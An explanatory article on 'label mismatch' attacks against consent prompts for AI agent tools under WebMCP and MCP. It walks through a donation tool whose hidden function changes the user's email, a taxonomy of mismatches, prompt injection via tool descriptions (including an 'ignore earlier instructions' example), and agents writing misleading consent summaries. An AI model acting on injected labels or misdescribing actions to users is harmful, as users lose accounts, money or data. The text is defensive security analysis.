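# Label mismatch attacks on AI agent consent prompts

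## Agent tools and the prompts that ask for consent

A label mismatch attack tricks a person using an AI agent into approving one action when the software will perform another. For example, the agent shows a dialog that reads "Donate $5 to this charity?" and the user clicks Allow, but the software behind the dialog changes the email address on the user's account.

An agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions for a user by calling tools. A tool is a function, a piece of code with defined inputs, that a website, a server or a program on the user's machine offers to agents. The model only produces text, so it calls a tool by writing a short structured request that names the tool and supplies the inputs, and the client carries out the request. The client is the browser, desktop application or other program that runs the agent, passes on its tool calls and shows dialogs to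 the user. A consent prompt is the dialog in which the client asks the user to approve or refuse a tool call.

Without a common format, every pairing of client and tool would need its own connector. The best-known format is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Under MCP, a server offers tools and a client connects to the server to use them. Anthropic calls MCP the industry standard, and its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits, up fourfold within the year.

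WebMCP is a proposal to give web pages a similar ability. A page registers JavaScript functions with the browser, and an agent can then call those functions instead of studying the page and clicking its buttons. The proposal comes from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, a forum at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. According to *Designing Websites for AI Agents with WebMCP* (Jones, 2026), an MCP server can offer tools when no related page is open, while a WebMCP tool belongs to the page on the screen and uses that page's current state and the user's active session. If the user has signed in, the tool acts as that user. This is convenient for a donation because the site may already hold a payment card, but it can also give the same tool access to the account's email address.

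### The parts of a tool definition

A page that offers a tool gives the browser a tool definition. The table follows *WebMCP*, the draft specification from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, and uses an invented donation tool as the example.

| Part | Purpose | Honest donation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Identifies the tool in a call; up to 128 plain letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and full stops | `donate` |
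| Title (optional) | Text by which the browser refers to the tool in its own interface | Donate to the shelter |
| Description | Ordinary language that helps the agent understand when and how to use the tool | Gives an amount in US dollars to the animal shelter that runs this site |
| Input schema (optional) | Machine-readable list of the inputs and their types | `amount`, a number |
| Hints (optional) | Machine-readable claims about the tool's behavior | Read-only: false |
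| Function | Code that runs when the agent calls the tool | Charges the card on file and returns a receipt |

Every row except the last belongs to the label, which is everything the tool's author says about the tool, including its parameter names. A hint is a claim in the label that software can read without interpreting prose, and it may be unverified. For example, the draft's `readOnlyHint` marks a tool as one that reads data and changes nothing. MCP has its own hints, including one for destructive tools and one for tools that interact with outside parties.

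The label and the function are separate items, and the same author writes both. Under the draft's registration procedure, the browser checks that no other tool on the page has taken the name, that the name and description are not empty, that the name uses permitted characters, and that it can convert the schema to text. It then stores the label and the function together in one record. No step compares the description with the code. In most cases, a label would also be too short to describe the code fully. Google's security guidance for tool authors (2026) recommends at most 500 characters for a description and 30 for a name.

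An author may also want to change a tool's function without changing the text that the model sees. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) records that participants resolved on 25 June to sketch an interface for updating the parts of a tool that the model does not see. One of them had described a page that replaces only the function, leaving the text in the model's context unchanged. Their reasons were ordinary engineering ones, developer convenience and the reuse of cached input, but the resolution shows how loosely the design couples the function to the text.

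The label is part of the model's text input, so it can also carry a prompt injection, which is text planted in that input to change what the model does.

### One honest donation, from registration to result

Suppose a user has an animal shelter's website open in a browser with a built-in agent, and the label on the shelter's tool accurately describes what the tool does.

1. The page loads and its script registers `donate`. The browser runs its checks and keeps the definition available while the page is active.

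2. The user types "give the shelter five dollars". The browser makes what the draft's editors call an observation, a snapshot that contains at least the tools of the page and its frames and often screenshots as well. The Web Machine Learning Community Group leaves it to each browser when to do this and in what format to present the tools to the agent.

3. The model compares the request with the labels in front of it and selects `donate`. The name and description do most of the work here, because the function stays behind in the page.

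4. The model fills in the amount. Google's *WebMCP and AI agents* illustrates a finished call with an appointment booking: the tool's name, `bookSlot`, followed by a date, a time, a name and an email address. The donation call is shorter and consists of `donate` and an `amount` of 5.

5. The client holds the call back and shows a consent prompt. The user reads it and clicks Allow.

6. The browser passes the amount to the function, which runs in the page and sends the donation to the shelter's server. Jones advises sites to run the same checks on such a request as on one from the visible page, since a neatly structured input can still be an improper one.

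7. The function returns a result to the agent, and the agent reports it to the user.

The author also writes the words in step 7. *WebMCP API Proposal* (Walderman, Nolan and colleagues, August 2025), which set out an early version of the design, gives the example of a stamp collector's website with a tool that adds a stamp to a database. The tool then returns a success message written as a template in the page's own code. An honest message of this kind is useful to the agent and the user, but it comes from the same source as the label, so a user who wanted independent confirmation of the donation would have to check a bank statement.

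WebMCP also has a variant for ordinary HTML forms, which changes steps 5 and 6. The page author adds a tool name and description to an existing form, and the browser builds the tool definition from the form's fields. Jones explains that the browser fills in the fields but leaves the user to submit the form, unless the author has also turned on automatic submission. The user then approves the donation by pressing the button on the shelter's own page, and the client may not show a separate dialog.

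### Where the words of a prompt come from

The draft does not specify the wording of the prompt in step 5. A client can draw on three sources for it and combine them in a single dialog.

A tool's author has some say in what a consent prompt contains and whether the user sees one. The WebMCP group acknowledges this in its security and privacy questionnaire for outside reviewers, to which Farolino (2026), an editor of the group's draft, directed the W3C's architecture reviewers in June. In response to a question about the control a site gains over the browser's native interface, the group says that the browser displays a tool's title when it refers to the tool, and that a tool's responses may appear in the interface or influence it. The group adds that hints can have an indirect effect, since a read-only hint may cause an agent to skip a confirmation step.

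An author can also write the entire question. The draft includes a function, `requestUserInteraction`, that lets a running tool pause and consult the user. Walderman and colleagues demonstrate it with a shopping tool whose code opens a dialog, written entirely by the page, that reads "Buy product" followed by the product's number. The tool then completes or cancels the purchase depending on what the user clicks. At the group's 14 May meeting, recorded in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), Brandon Walderman of Microsoft pointed out that the agent need not know the exchange took place, because it receives only the final result.

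The agent's model can also write the prompt as a summary of what it is about to do, such as "I'm going to donate $5 to the shelter from your saved card." This is usually easier to read than a title and a row of parameters, and it can connect the call to what the user asked for. But the model has no record of the function's execution and bases the summary on the label, the rest of the page and perhaps earlier results. The summary can therefore describe the label accurately and still add no evidence about the code.

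Finally, the client can display the arguments of the call, here `amount: 5`. The function will receive these exact values, and ordinary software can copy them into the dialog without a model paraphrasing them. But the tool's author still chose the name "amount" and wrote the code that determines what happens with the number 5.

### When a client decides to ask

A client that asked about every call would interrupt its user constantly, so current clients use various rules to decide when to ask. ChatGPT's desktop application, which can call WebMCP tools in its built-in browser, bases the decision on the kind of action. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, it asks for permission before interacting with a website and for confirmation again before sensitive activities, including purchases, deletions, changes to account permissions and the sharing of personal information.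 Immediately before sharing personal information, it explains what it will send, where and why, even if the user has already approved the site or the task. OpenAI also describes a review of each tool, and of the information the tool would receive, before every call. Users can open a list of a site's tools from the address bar and see whether each one reads information or makes changes.

To apply such a list of sensitive activities, a client has to judge what a call will do before the call runs. Much of that judgment can rest on the tool's label. Google (2026) advises agent developers to treat every WebMCP tool as one that changes something unless its description or read-only hint clearly states otherwise, which means a tool's author can lift this cautious default. Google also advises tool authors to put a `consequentialHint` on actions that are high-stakes or hard to undo, such as booking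 travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can request confirmation.

Participants in the May meeting had found it hard to settle what such a hint should mean. Johann Hofmann, who had raised the issue, leaned toward marking whether an action is reversible. He gave the example of email, where drafting is reversible but sending is not. A calendar invitation that goes out to other people was harder to classify. When Dominic Farolino suggested putting warnings in the description instead, Hofmann objected that the hint was not meant for the model. He wanted a signal that a browser could act on by fixed rule in settings where the model is less trusted, for example by withholding certain tools from the agent. The participants resolved to collect use cases, and by September Google's guidance included the consequential hint.

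The official MCP blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported in March that most MCP clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed and draw no finer distinctions after that. At that time, no MCP client displayed hints as context in its approval prompts.

### The status of WebMCP

WebMCP is still a draft, and its front page states that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the standards track. Its three editors work at Microsoft and Google. Starting with version 149, Chrome offers it in an origin trial, which lets websites sign up to use an experimental feature. Google (2026), in an overview last updated on 7 October, warns that the design may change. Companies have begun to build on it anyway. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* reports that in August Shopify announced WebMCP tools on every storefront that uses its Liquid templates, that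 Cloudflare released a developer preview, and that OpenAI added site tools to ChatGPT on 25 August.

On 25 June 2026 the group resolved to begin a wide review, in which other W3C groups examine the draft for problems with architecture, privacy and security. The Technical Architecture Group (TAG) handles the architecture review, which has been slow and contentious. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the public record of that review, lists a negative position from WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, while Mozilla was working on an updated one. On 26 October the TAG posted interim concerns and stressed that they were not its decision. One concern is that WebMCP creates a description of a page that only agents see, so users may not know which tools exist unless they ask the agent. The TAG also suggested a new name, because WebMCP covers tool registration and otherwise has nothing to do with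 the MCP protocol.

The consent prompt is one of the unfinished parts of the WebMCP draft. In the May version, the steps for `requestUserInteraction` were just a note to fill them in later. At a TAG discussion on 21 September, Marcos Cáceres, one of the reviewers, said that the permissioning layer was still missing and that the people working on WebMCP knew it. For now, each client decides when to ask and what to show.

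## What counts as a label mismatch

Ordinary software does many things its dialogs don't mention. When a user donates to an animal shelter, the site also writes a line in a server log, sends a receipt and perhaps updates a counter on the home page. Nobody would call these deceptive, so a definition of label mismatch has to exclude them while still covering a hidden change to the user's email address.

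Let *P* be the consent prompt, *X* the set of effects that a reasonable reader of *P* would expect, and *E* the set of effects that the tool causes when it runs. A label mismatch exists when *E* contains something material that *X* does not:

*there is an effect e in E ∖ X, and e is material*

*E ∖ X* means everything in *E* that is not in *X*. A label mismatch attack is an intentional label mismatch.

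The definition compares the prompt with the effect, which can give a different result from comparing the label with the code. If a tool's label is false but the client writes an accurate prompt from a better source, there is no mismatch. The client can also cause a mismatch when the label is true, by leaving the important part of the label out of the dialog.

The reasonable reader is hypothetical. Real users often click Allow without reading and expect nothing in particular, so their expectations would make a poor standard. The reasonable reader also knows what the user asked for. A prompt that says only "Continue?" could mean almost anything, but after the request "give the shelter five dollars" the reader would take it to mean the donation. If the definition ignored the request, an attacker could escape it by keeping the prompt vague.

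An effect is material if a reasonable user who knew about it might have refused, or at least stopped to ask. This test leaves room for disagreement, which the WebMCP group encountered when it tried to design a hint for important actions. According to W3C's minutes of the May meeting, Victor Huang of Microsoft worried that developers would apply the word "consequential" too loosely, and Johann Hofmann suggested "noticeable by other people" as a possible test. Benjamin VanderSloot objected to treating every web action as one that reaches the outside world, citing adding an item to a shopping cart as a counterexample.

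The email change shows why a single test of this kind is not enough. The user can reverse the change until somebody exploits it, and other people are unlikely to notice it, but it is still material because of what it lets an attacker do next.

Even a tool that changes nothing on the site can have a material effect. Huang's slides, *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (2025), give the example of a shop's dress search. A search that takes a size and a price is harmless. If it also takes the shopper's age, location and whether she is pregnant, the shop can collect private facts that the agent has about her. A user who approves a dress search does not expect to tell the shop about a pregnancy, although a prompt that listed every argument would at least give her a chance to notice.

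The definition applies only where a prompt appears, and often none does. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 41 MCP hosts, made up of 25 applications that run MCP tools and 16 developer kits for building such applications. In a default setup, 7 of the hosts prompt before an ordinary tool call, while 32 have no approval step, including 16 of the applications and all the developer kits. Six of those 32 do, by default, show users questions that a server sends, so whoever supplies the tool may have written the only question the user sees.

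A false label can still do harm on a host that never prompts, by misleading the model. A false read-only hint is a different failure because it can remove the prompt. VS Code, one of the 7 hosts that prompt, skips the prompt for tools marked read-only.

A deliberate mismatch is often the work of the tool's author, but it could also come from someone who has tampered with a script on the page or planted text to distort the agent's summary. The immediate harm is the same whether a user loses an account to a bug or to an attack. Intent matters for the defense because an attacker can study a client's new check and write a tool that passes it, while a bug doesn't change in response.

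### The donation example in full

Suppose the shelter's page loads a script from a fundraising supplier, and an attacker has tampered with it. The script now registers the `donate` tool with the accurate label from the previous section, word for word. Only the tool's function is different.

The user, who has signed in to the shelter's site, asks the agent to give five dollars. The model finds a tool described as doing exactly this and calls it with an `amount` of 5. The client shows a prompt with the title "Donate to the shelter" and the line `amount: 5`. The user checks the number and clicks Allow.

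The function now runs inside the page and sends the shelter's server the same kind of request that the account settings page sends when a user edits their email address, but with the attacker's address. If the site lets signed-in users make this change without retyping their password, the server treats the request as ordinary and saves the new address. The function then returns a message thanking the user for the $5 donation, and the agent repeats it, although no money has moved.

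Some days later the attacker opens the shelter's sign-in page and clicks "Forgot password". *Attack Techniques*, a blog post on phishing by a Microsoft Defender product manager, points out that most sites tie password recovery to an email address. The reset link goes to the attacker, who sets a new password, takes over the account, and can use the saved card in any way the site allows an account holder to. The real owner can no longer sign in, and any reset link they request also goes to the attacker.

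Under the definition, *X* contains a $5 charge, a $5 gift to the shelter and probably a receipt. *E* contains a new email address on the account and has no elements in common with *X*.

The number in the prompt was accurate throughout, but a tool's effect depends on more than its inputs:

*E = f(a, s)*

Here *a* stands for the arguments, *s* for the state of the site and the user's session, and *f* for the function. The prompt shows *a* exactly but only a label for *f*. The attacker's function never uses the amount, so it makes the same change to the email address whether the user approves $5 or $500. Checking the amount carefully doesn't protect the user and may reassure them.

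The attacker's email address is also missing from the arguments, because the attacker wrote it into the code. A client that displayed every argument in full would still not have shown it.

This example is an illustration, not a reported incident. The WebMCP group has discussed a closely related concern in its issue 44, on permissions for specific actions. According to the summary in W3C's minutes of 11 December 2025, destructive actions will probably always need some form of user consent, but malicious actors could exploit website text that appears in a privileged browser interface. Users have learned to trust the browser's dialogs more than web pages, so they may also trust a tool's title when it appears in one. Huang added at the meeting that pages mostly supply their tools dynamically, so there is no way to check them.

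By November 2025, the WebMCP document already stated that nothing guarantees a match between a tool's declared intent and its actual behavior. Tom Jones (2025) quoted the sentence that month in a comment on an issue of the W3C's security interest group.

### Four kinds of mismatch

The same prompt, "Donate $5 to the shelter", can go wrong in four ways.

| Kind | What the tool does |
|---|---|
| Substitution | Changes the account's email address and donates nothing |
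| Addition | Donates $5 and also changes the email address |
| Understatement | Donates $5 now and again every month |
| Change after approval | Would have donated $5 when the user clicked Allow, but does something else by the time it runs |

Substitution has the largest gap between prompt and effect. It can leave a trace because the promised action never happens, so a user who checks a bank statement will find no donation. An attacker can avoid this by swapping only the recipient. If the $5 goes to the attacker under a plausible business name, the amount on the statement matches the prompt.

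Addition is harder to notice because everything the user asked for still happens. The donation appears on the bank statement and the shelter sends a real receipt, but the email change happens too. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) gives a similar example of a tool described as "search local files by name". It returns the right files, so a user who tests it will find that it works, but it also uploads the user's search terms to a remote server.

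That paper studies the gap between a tool's description and its code, and its category of "undeclared side effects" is close to addition. It covers effects that the code has and the description omits, such as lasting changes to a system's state, data sent elsewhere and heavy use of resources. For state changes the paper's condition is

*there is an effect e in Ψ(act) ∖ Ψ(claim), and e mutates state*

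where Ψ(act) is the set of the code's side effects and Ψ(claim) the set that the description declares. This has the same shape as the definition of a label mismatch, with the description in place of the prompt and "mutates state" in place of "material". The substitution matters in practice. An undeclared entry in a permanent log meets the paper's condition, but few users would refuse a donation over it. For resource use the paper does set a threshold, and counts an effect only when its cost exceeds a fixed amount.

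The paper also has a category for tools that do less than their labels describe. Suppose a tool is labelled as turning on two-step sign-in but does nothing. The user may be worse off, because they believe the account has a protection it lacks. But the tool has caused no effect that the user did not approve, so *E ∖ X* is empty and the case falls outside the definition, which covers what a person unknowingly allows to happen. A false promise of safety needs separate treatment.

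In an understatement, the prompt names the right action but makes it sound smaller than it is. For example, the prompt describes a donation to the shelter, but the tool makes the donation every month. A tool might also delete a folder after a prompt about one file, or share a document with a whole company after a prompt about one colleague. The later charges are additional effects, so understatement could count as a form of addition. It deserves its own name because it can pass a check that would catch other additions. A client that sorts actions into broad types would find a payment in both the prompt and the effect, and detect no conflict.

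In a change after approval, the prompt may be accurate when the user reads it, but *f* or *s* changes before the tool runs. Suppose the user chooses "always allow" for the shelter's donation tool, and a week later the page registers a different function under the same label. The approval still applies, although the tool no longer performs the action the user approved. The WebMCP group's plan to let pages update a function without changing its text would make such a swap easier.

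*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* uses the term "stale consent" for cases where the same approved call has a different effect because something around it has changed. This often happens without an attacker. One cause is an alias, a short name that the software expands only when it acts. A user might approve a message to "the board" on Monday, and someone might join the list before the message goes out on Tuesday. Another cause is a query that the software runs again after approval, so that "delete drafts older than 30 days" includes a draft that was 29 days old when the user approved the deletion. Default values can also change. A user might approve a donation from "the default card", then make a company card the default before the donation goes through.

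The paper tested tool calls that language models proposed in four simulated settings, under four designs for the tools' interfaces. Designs that let a call refer to an object indirectly, through a handle that the software resolves later, produced substantially more opportunities for stale consent than designs that named the exact object. The remedy, called binding, ties an approval to one exact action.

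### When the agent writes the false words

All four kinds can occur even when the tool's author describes it accurately. Suppose the shelter offers two tools, `donate_once` and `donate_monthly`, and the model chooses the monthly one by mistake. It then writes the prompt as "I'm going to donate $5 to the shelter." Both tools' labels match their functions, so comparing them would reveal nothing wrong. But the user thinks they are approving a single donation, and the tool sets up a monthly one.

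A consent prompt that leaves out the word "monthly" when the action repeats every month is a label mismatch, because the prompt and the effect differ. It is an attack only if someone caused the omission deliberately, for example by planting text on the page that leads the model to drop the word. If the model left the word out by mistake, the user has the same reason to complain, but there is no attacker to stop.

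Public discussion sometimes confuses errors that start with the tool and errors that start with the model. In the comment that quotes the sentence about declared intent, Tom Jones also complained that generative AI makes things up and that this seems impossible to fix. He imagined an agent ordering goods from Amazon on his credit card and leaving him with the bill. The sentence he quoted is about tools that behave differently from what their developers declare, but his complaint is mostly about models. He proposed a separate layer to test the intent against the results, which would have to deal with both kinds of error, while a review of tool labels would catch only those that start with the tool.

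The difference also affects who can fix the problem. If the tool's author wrote a false label, a better summary from the model will not help, because the summary is based on that label. If the label was accurate and the summary was wrong, the client could have avoided the error by showing the tool's title and description next to the summary.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

**An ambiguous name.** Huang's slides describe a shopping site with a tool called `finalizeCart`, which could mean "review cart contents" or "complete purchase". In his scenario, the user only wants to look at the cart. If the agent takes the name to mean a review, it could call the tool and complete a purchase by mistake. Huang asks whether the agent would be at fault for guessing wrong, or the site for not testing its names with different browser agents. He also says the site might blame the agent. A note on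 the slide says this is "not really" a security concern.

Under the definition, the answer depends on the prompt. If the prompt reads "Show your final cart", a completed purchase is clearly a mismatch. If it shows only the name `finalizeCart`, a reader who knows that the user asked to see the cart would probably expect to see it, perhaps with some unease about the word "finalize", so a purchase is probably still a mismatch, though a weaker one. If the site chose the name innocently, neither version is an attack, and the slide's note seems right.

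The note would not apply to a site that chose the name because it produces accidental purchases. An outsider looking at the name, the code and the sale could not tell such a site from a careless one, so an attacker who expects to be questioned later can use an ambiguous name and claim carelessness. A client can avoid this problem by asking a clear question, such as "Buy these three items for $84?", whenever a tool might complete a purchase.

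A developer writes a donation function that saves the donor's billing details after each payment, but by mistake it also replaces the account's email with the billing email. If a user pays with a partner's card, password resets might then go to the partner. This is a mismatch even though nobody intended it, because the effect is material and the prompt did not mention it.

A bug can become an intentional mismatch without any change to the code. If the developer learns that a bug turns single gifts into monthly ones and leaves it in place for the extra income, the mismatch is now intentional. The same is true if an outsider discovers the bug and exploits it by steering people toward the tool.

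Suppose the donation tool's description runs to several paragraphs, with a sentence near the end explaining that donating also replaces the account's email address with that of a "giving coordinator". The label is now accurate, but whether there is a mismatch depends on what the user sees. If the client shows only the title and the amount, the tool's developer has disclosed the change to the model but not to the user, who would not expect it.

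A mismatch is harder to judge when the client puts the full description in a scrolling box, because the author can argue that the user could have read it. The standard is what a reasonable reader would expect, and people approving a $5 gift do not usually scroll through several paragraphs looking for a change to their account. An effect this unusual and serious belongs where the user will see it before clicking. A routine detail, such as the shelter recording the gift in its books, can reasonably stay further down.

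A mismatch does not by itself mean the author is at fault. The author may have written the disclosure in good faith, without knowing that the client would cut it off. But putting the disclosure at the end because clients cut off long text is an attack, even if the full label is accurate.

A translation error can cause a mismatch even when a site describes its tool correctly. Suppose a German charity titles a tool *Monatsspende* ("monthly donation"), and the client translates this as "Donation" for an English-speaking user. The label is an understatement, because the user expects one payment and agrees to many. The reasonable reader has to be someone who reads the language on the screen, since the user never sees the original. Huang's slides raise the question of whether sites should also test their names and descriptions in different languages. This would help with errors a site can foresee,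 but a dishonest author could use the same tests to find words that translate badly.

### Prompt injection, clickjacking and consent phishing

Several better-known attacks also end with a user allowing something harmful. One way to distinguish a label mismatch from these is to imagine that the client replaces the prompt's text with a perfect description of the effect. In the donation example, this defeats the attack because the user reads "Change your account email to an address you do not recognize" and refuses.

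**Prompt injection through a tool's description** targets the model. Google calls tool definitions "malicious manifests" when their names, parameters or descriptions contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. Huang gives the example of a weather tool whose name contains an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and supply the user's location. This can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text, with no firm boundary between them.

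The false donation tool contains no such instruction. The user wanted to donate, and the model chose the tool labeled for donations. A filter that searches labels for suspicious commands would find only an ordinary sentence about an animal shelter. Injection can also succeed when every prompt is accurate. For example, an injected instruction might lead the agent to request the user's location for a weather tool, and the client might accurately display "Share your location with this site?", which the user can still refuse. The two attacks combine when an injected instruction misleads the model into writing a false summary for the prompt, which then misleads the user.

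In a typical **clickjacking** attack, the attacker places an invisible copy of a real page over a decoy, so that a user who tries to press "Play" presses a real "Allow" button they cannot see. The words on the hidden button may be entirely accurate, and improving them would not help because the user never reads them. Defenses against clickjacking try to ensure that a dialog is visible and that the user has had time to notice it. The donation attack passes any such check because the user sees the whole dialog, reads it and presses the button they meant to press.

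**Consent phishing** misleads users about why they should approve a request. *Attack Techniques* describes an email that links to a genuine account page, where the user can grant an outside application access to their mailbox. The attacker has little control over that page but full control over the email, and uses the email to prepare the user to accept. Filters that look for fake sites don't block the page because it is legitimate. Even a perfect prompt would not reliably help, since the request for mailbox access may already be accurate and the user has been misled about why to grant it.

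The post's example of a PayPal scam is similar. PayPal lets people send requests for money with their own text attached, and the request arrives in a real email from PayPal, which Outlook marks as coming from a trusted sender. The prompt to pay can show the correct amount and recipient, but the scammer's invented reason tricks the user into paying.

A consent phishing campaign can also include a label mismatch. In the mailbox example, the malicious application used the name "Outlook Mail" and a matching icon, and the genuine permission dialog displayed both. The list of permissions may have been accurate, but a reasonable reader would have expected the access to go to Microsoft's own mail program, not a stranger's application. A dialog that identified the application's real publisher might have stopped that part of the attack.

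## When a false label gives an attacker something new

The shelter keeps its donors' email addresses in its own database, so the people who run it could change one at any time without an agent, a tool or a prompt. Why, then, would a dishonest site bother with a false label?

### The authority objection

The argument that false labels on websites add no danger has three premises and a conclusion:

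1. A WebMCP tool's function is ordinary code on the site's page.
2. Other code on the same page can produce the same effect without a tool call.
3. Someone who can already produce an effect gains nothing by tricking the user into approving it.
4. Therefore, a false label on a website's tool gives an attacker nothing new.

The WebMCP group's documents support the first premise. Its *Security Privacy Questionnaire* describes a tool's function as ordinary JavaScript that runs in the page's existing environment. The group counts a tool call as a new way to start a script, because an agent can now invoke the function directly with structured inputs, but starting a script this way doesn't give it any new powers.

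The second premise holds for the email change as described so far. The user has signed in, and the browser attaches that session to requests from any script on the shelter's page, so a script could send the change as soon as the page loads. The fundraising supplier's compromised script could do the same, because it runs with the page's full authority. The attacker in that example never needed the agent or the click on Allow. The false donation may even have made the attack easier to notice than a silent script would have, because the user could see that the payment was missing.

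So the objection holds for the basic version of the attack. The user still loses the account, but could have lost it on an ordinary visit. The group similarly says in the questionnaire that tools may wrap purchases or account changes, but that this risk is not specific to WebMCP. Google opens its guidance for agent developers by noting that malicious input from untrusted content is a threat even without WebMCP. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* quotes Chrome's reminder that a browser extension with permission for a site can already run its own code on the page.

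The third premise is less secure, because an approved call can bring the attacker more than the effect itself. To see whether it does, compare what the same attacker can achieve in two situations. Let *R₀* be the set of outcomes within reach without an approved call, and *R₁* the set within reach with one. The false label gives the attacker something new when

*R₁ ∖ R₀ is not empty*

Four things could put an outcome in that set: data the agent supplies, access the client attaches, an action only the user can take, and a record suggesting the user agreed. This list is an analysis that no single source provides, though several support parts of it.

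### The W3C discussion of injected code

James Garbutt raised a related objection on 11 December 2025, when the WebMCP group was discussing consent for destructive actions. According to W3C's minutes, he asked whether this was more of a user experience question, since an agent can already write a script and inject it into a page, and that script could be as destructive as a tool. He meant code that comes from the agent or its developer, not a compromised script that the page itself loads.

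Brandon Walderman agreed that anyone can write a malicious agent that controls Chrome through its debugging interface, but said few people would do this in mainstream use and the browser could mediate for the vast majority. Garbutt answered that the user need not be a developer, since someone might install a community-built MCP server that isn't malicious but interacts with WebMCP and ends up taking similarly destructive actions. Walderman called this a valid concern and said there is always some way around consent checks on the agent's side, such as an extension that doesn't present them. Johann Hofmann suggested making consent a firm requirement in the specification.

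Walderman's reply answers Garbutt well. A safeguard can be worth having even if an expert can get around it, because most people use an ordinary browser. But the reply doesn't answer the authority objection. A browser can show a prompt before a tool call, but it shows none before a page's ordinary scripts run. A dishonest site could therefore avoid the prompt by using a script instead of the tool, so the prompt helps only against attackers who need the tool call.

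To identify those attackers, the group needs a threat model, a written account of who might attack, what they can already do and what they want. In November 2025 the group resolved that WebMCP needed one to evaluate the role of consent through the browser. According to W3C's minutes of the 14 May 2026 meeting, Hofmann had no draft to report, and Dominic Farolino said that the model existed "in our heads".

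### Data that the agent supplies

A website's code can read the site's own pages and records, but not what an agent has learned about the user elsewhere. Huang assumes in his slides that an agent may have the user's preferences, browsing history and payment information, and may draw on context from several websites. In the WebMCP example his dress search is based on, the user never states a size, but the agent already has it from personalization and may convert it to European units for the site.

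Suppose the shelter's `donate` tool has extra fields for the donor's employer and income, described as being for a tax receipt. The shelter has the user's email address and card but doesn't know their income. If the agent fills in the fields and the user approves, the shelter can sell the answers to a data broker. This attack is realistic even when the shelter is dishonest, because the shelter controls its own site but not the agent's information about the user.

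WebMCP's developers have debated how new this problem is. The project's security and privacy questionnaire calls excessive requests for personal data a novel challenge for people who build agents, but says WebMCP makes the problem no worse than tools in other settings do. In the GitHub review of a draft, victorhuangwq's *Add security and privacy questionnaire*, one participant imagined a tool that asks for the computer's operating system and processor model, which a local agent could easily supply. Another preferred to treat the agent as an extension of the user, and pointed out that a site could always ask a person to enter technical information in a form. A contributor replied that an agent may share the data semi-automatically, without the person explicitly doing so.

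An agent that fills in ordinary web forms could give away the same facts, so the danger comes more from the agent than from WebMCP. But the shelter still gains an advantage when an agent supplies someone's income, because a person typing it into a donation form would have time to wonder why the shelter wants it.

### Access that the client attaches

According to a discussion document from the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, WebMCP tools inherit the user's browser session, while MCP uses custom keys or OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting software limited access to an account. With OAuth, the client receives a token, a string of characters that it attaches to later requests as proof of permission.

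By inference, a dishonest site gains no new access from a WebMCP call, because its page already has the user's session. An MCP call, however, may carry a token that the server's operator could not have produced. If the token works only on the operator's own server, it gives access to records the operator already controls. The operator gains more if the token also works on someone else's system.

For example, a user might connect an agent to an independent giving service that offers a `donate` tool for many charities. To donate, the client sends the service a token for the user's shelter account. If the token also permits account changes, the service could use it to replace the account's email address after the user approves a $5 gift. This version is realistic, but it depends on an overly broad token. *Known Security Issues With WebMCP*, a list of problems in an early browser extension called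 MCP-B, notes that users of traditional MCP explicitly grant OAuth scopes, the permissions a token carries. The user or the shelter could therefore have limited the token to donations.

The false label also matters less once the service has the token, because the service could save the token and change the email later without a prompt.

### Actions that only the user can take

Many sites ask for a password or a one-time code before they change an email address. A script on the page has the user's session but not the password, so the attacker needs the user's help and the objection's second premise fails.

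When a user approves a donation, the attacker gets a believable moment to ask for their password, since people expect a security check during a payment. The tool could pause and show a dialog asking the user to "confirm your identity to complete your gift", then use the password to authorize the email change. This is probably the most realistic way for a compromised script on the shelter's page to exploit the donation prompt. The script could show a false password request without any agent, so the tool call only makes the request more believable.

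At the WebMCP group's May meeting, Walderman passed on a colleague's concern that a malicious page could ask for the user's attention too often, and Benjamin VanderSloot warned of an abusive site "hammering away". Limiting the number of requests would help with that, but it wouldn't prevent the donation attack, which requires only one request.

The click on Allow might also be useful to an attacker. Browsers reserve certain functions, such as opening a new window, for the moments after a user clicks on the page. If a browser counted approval of a tool call as such a click, an attacker could use a false label to unlock those functions, though this would be a much smaller gain than a password.

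### A record that the user agreed

A false label can lead a user to create an approval in their own client. A dishonest site normally can't create that approval itself, although it can write anything in its own database.

Such a record would matter in the dispute Tom Jones (2025) feared over who pays when an agent orders goods the user didn't want. *Known Security Issues With WebMCP* links such disputes to agents breaking traditional security's assumption that actions reflect the user's intent.

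In the donation example, the shelter's server log would show that a signed-in user changed their email address, and the client log might show that the user approved a tool call a second earlier. Together, the two entries make it look as if the user consented to the change. A client log that also kept the prompt's text, "Donate to the shelter" and `amount: 5`, would help the user by showing that they had agreed to something else. The attacker benefits only if the client log lacks this detail or nobody compares it with what the call did.

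A record of the user's approval is more useful to an attacker in a payment dispute than in an account theft. The operator of a site that turns a $5 gift into a monthly charge wants to keep the money, so they have reason to cite the approval when the donor complains. A thief who takes over an account rarely needs to argue that the owner agreed. How much weight a bank or court would give the record is a separate legal question.

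### Five attackers compared

The second column of the table follows largely from how WebMCP and MCP work. The other two are analysis.

| Attacker | Authority already held | What an approved call can add | Most realistic donation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site itself | Its database, its pages and the user's session there | Data from the agent; a record of consent | Collects the donor's income "for a tax receipt" |
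| Third-party script on an honest site | Everything that the page's own code can do | Data from the agent; a password or code from the user | Changes the email after asking the user to "confirm" the gift |
| Embedded frame from another origin | Its own content and server | Data from the agent, including payment details | Takes the $5 while posing as the shelter |
| Operator of an MCP server | Its server and any access the user granted earlier | Data from the agent; tokens from the client | Uses a broad token to change the email |
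| Someone who alters an installed tool | After the alteration, whatever the tool could already do | Data and tokens meant for the honest version | Acts under an "always allow" from before the change |

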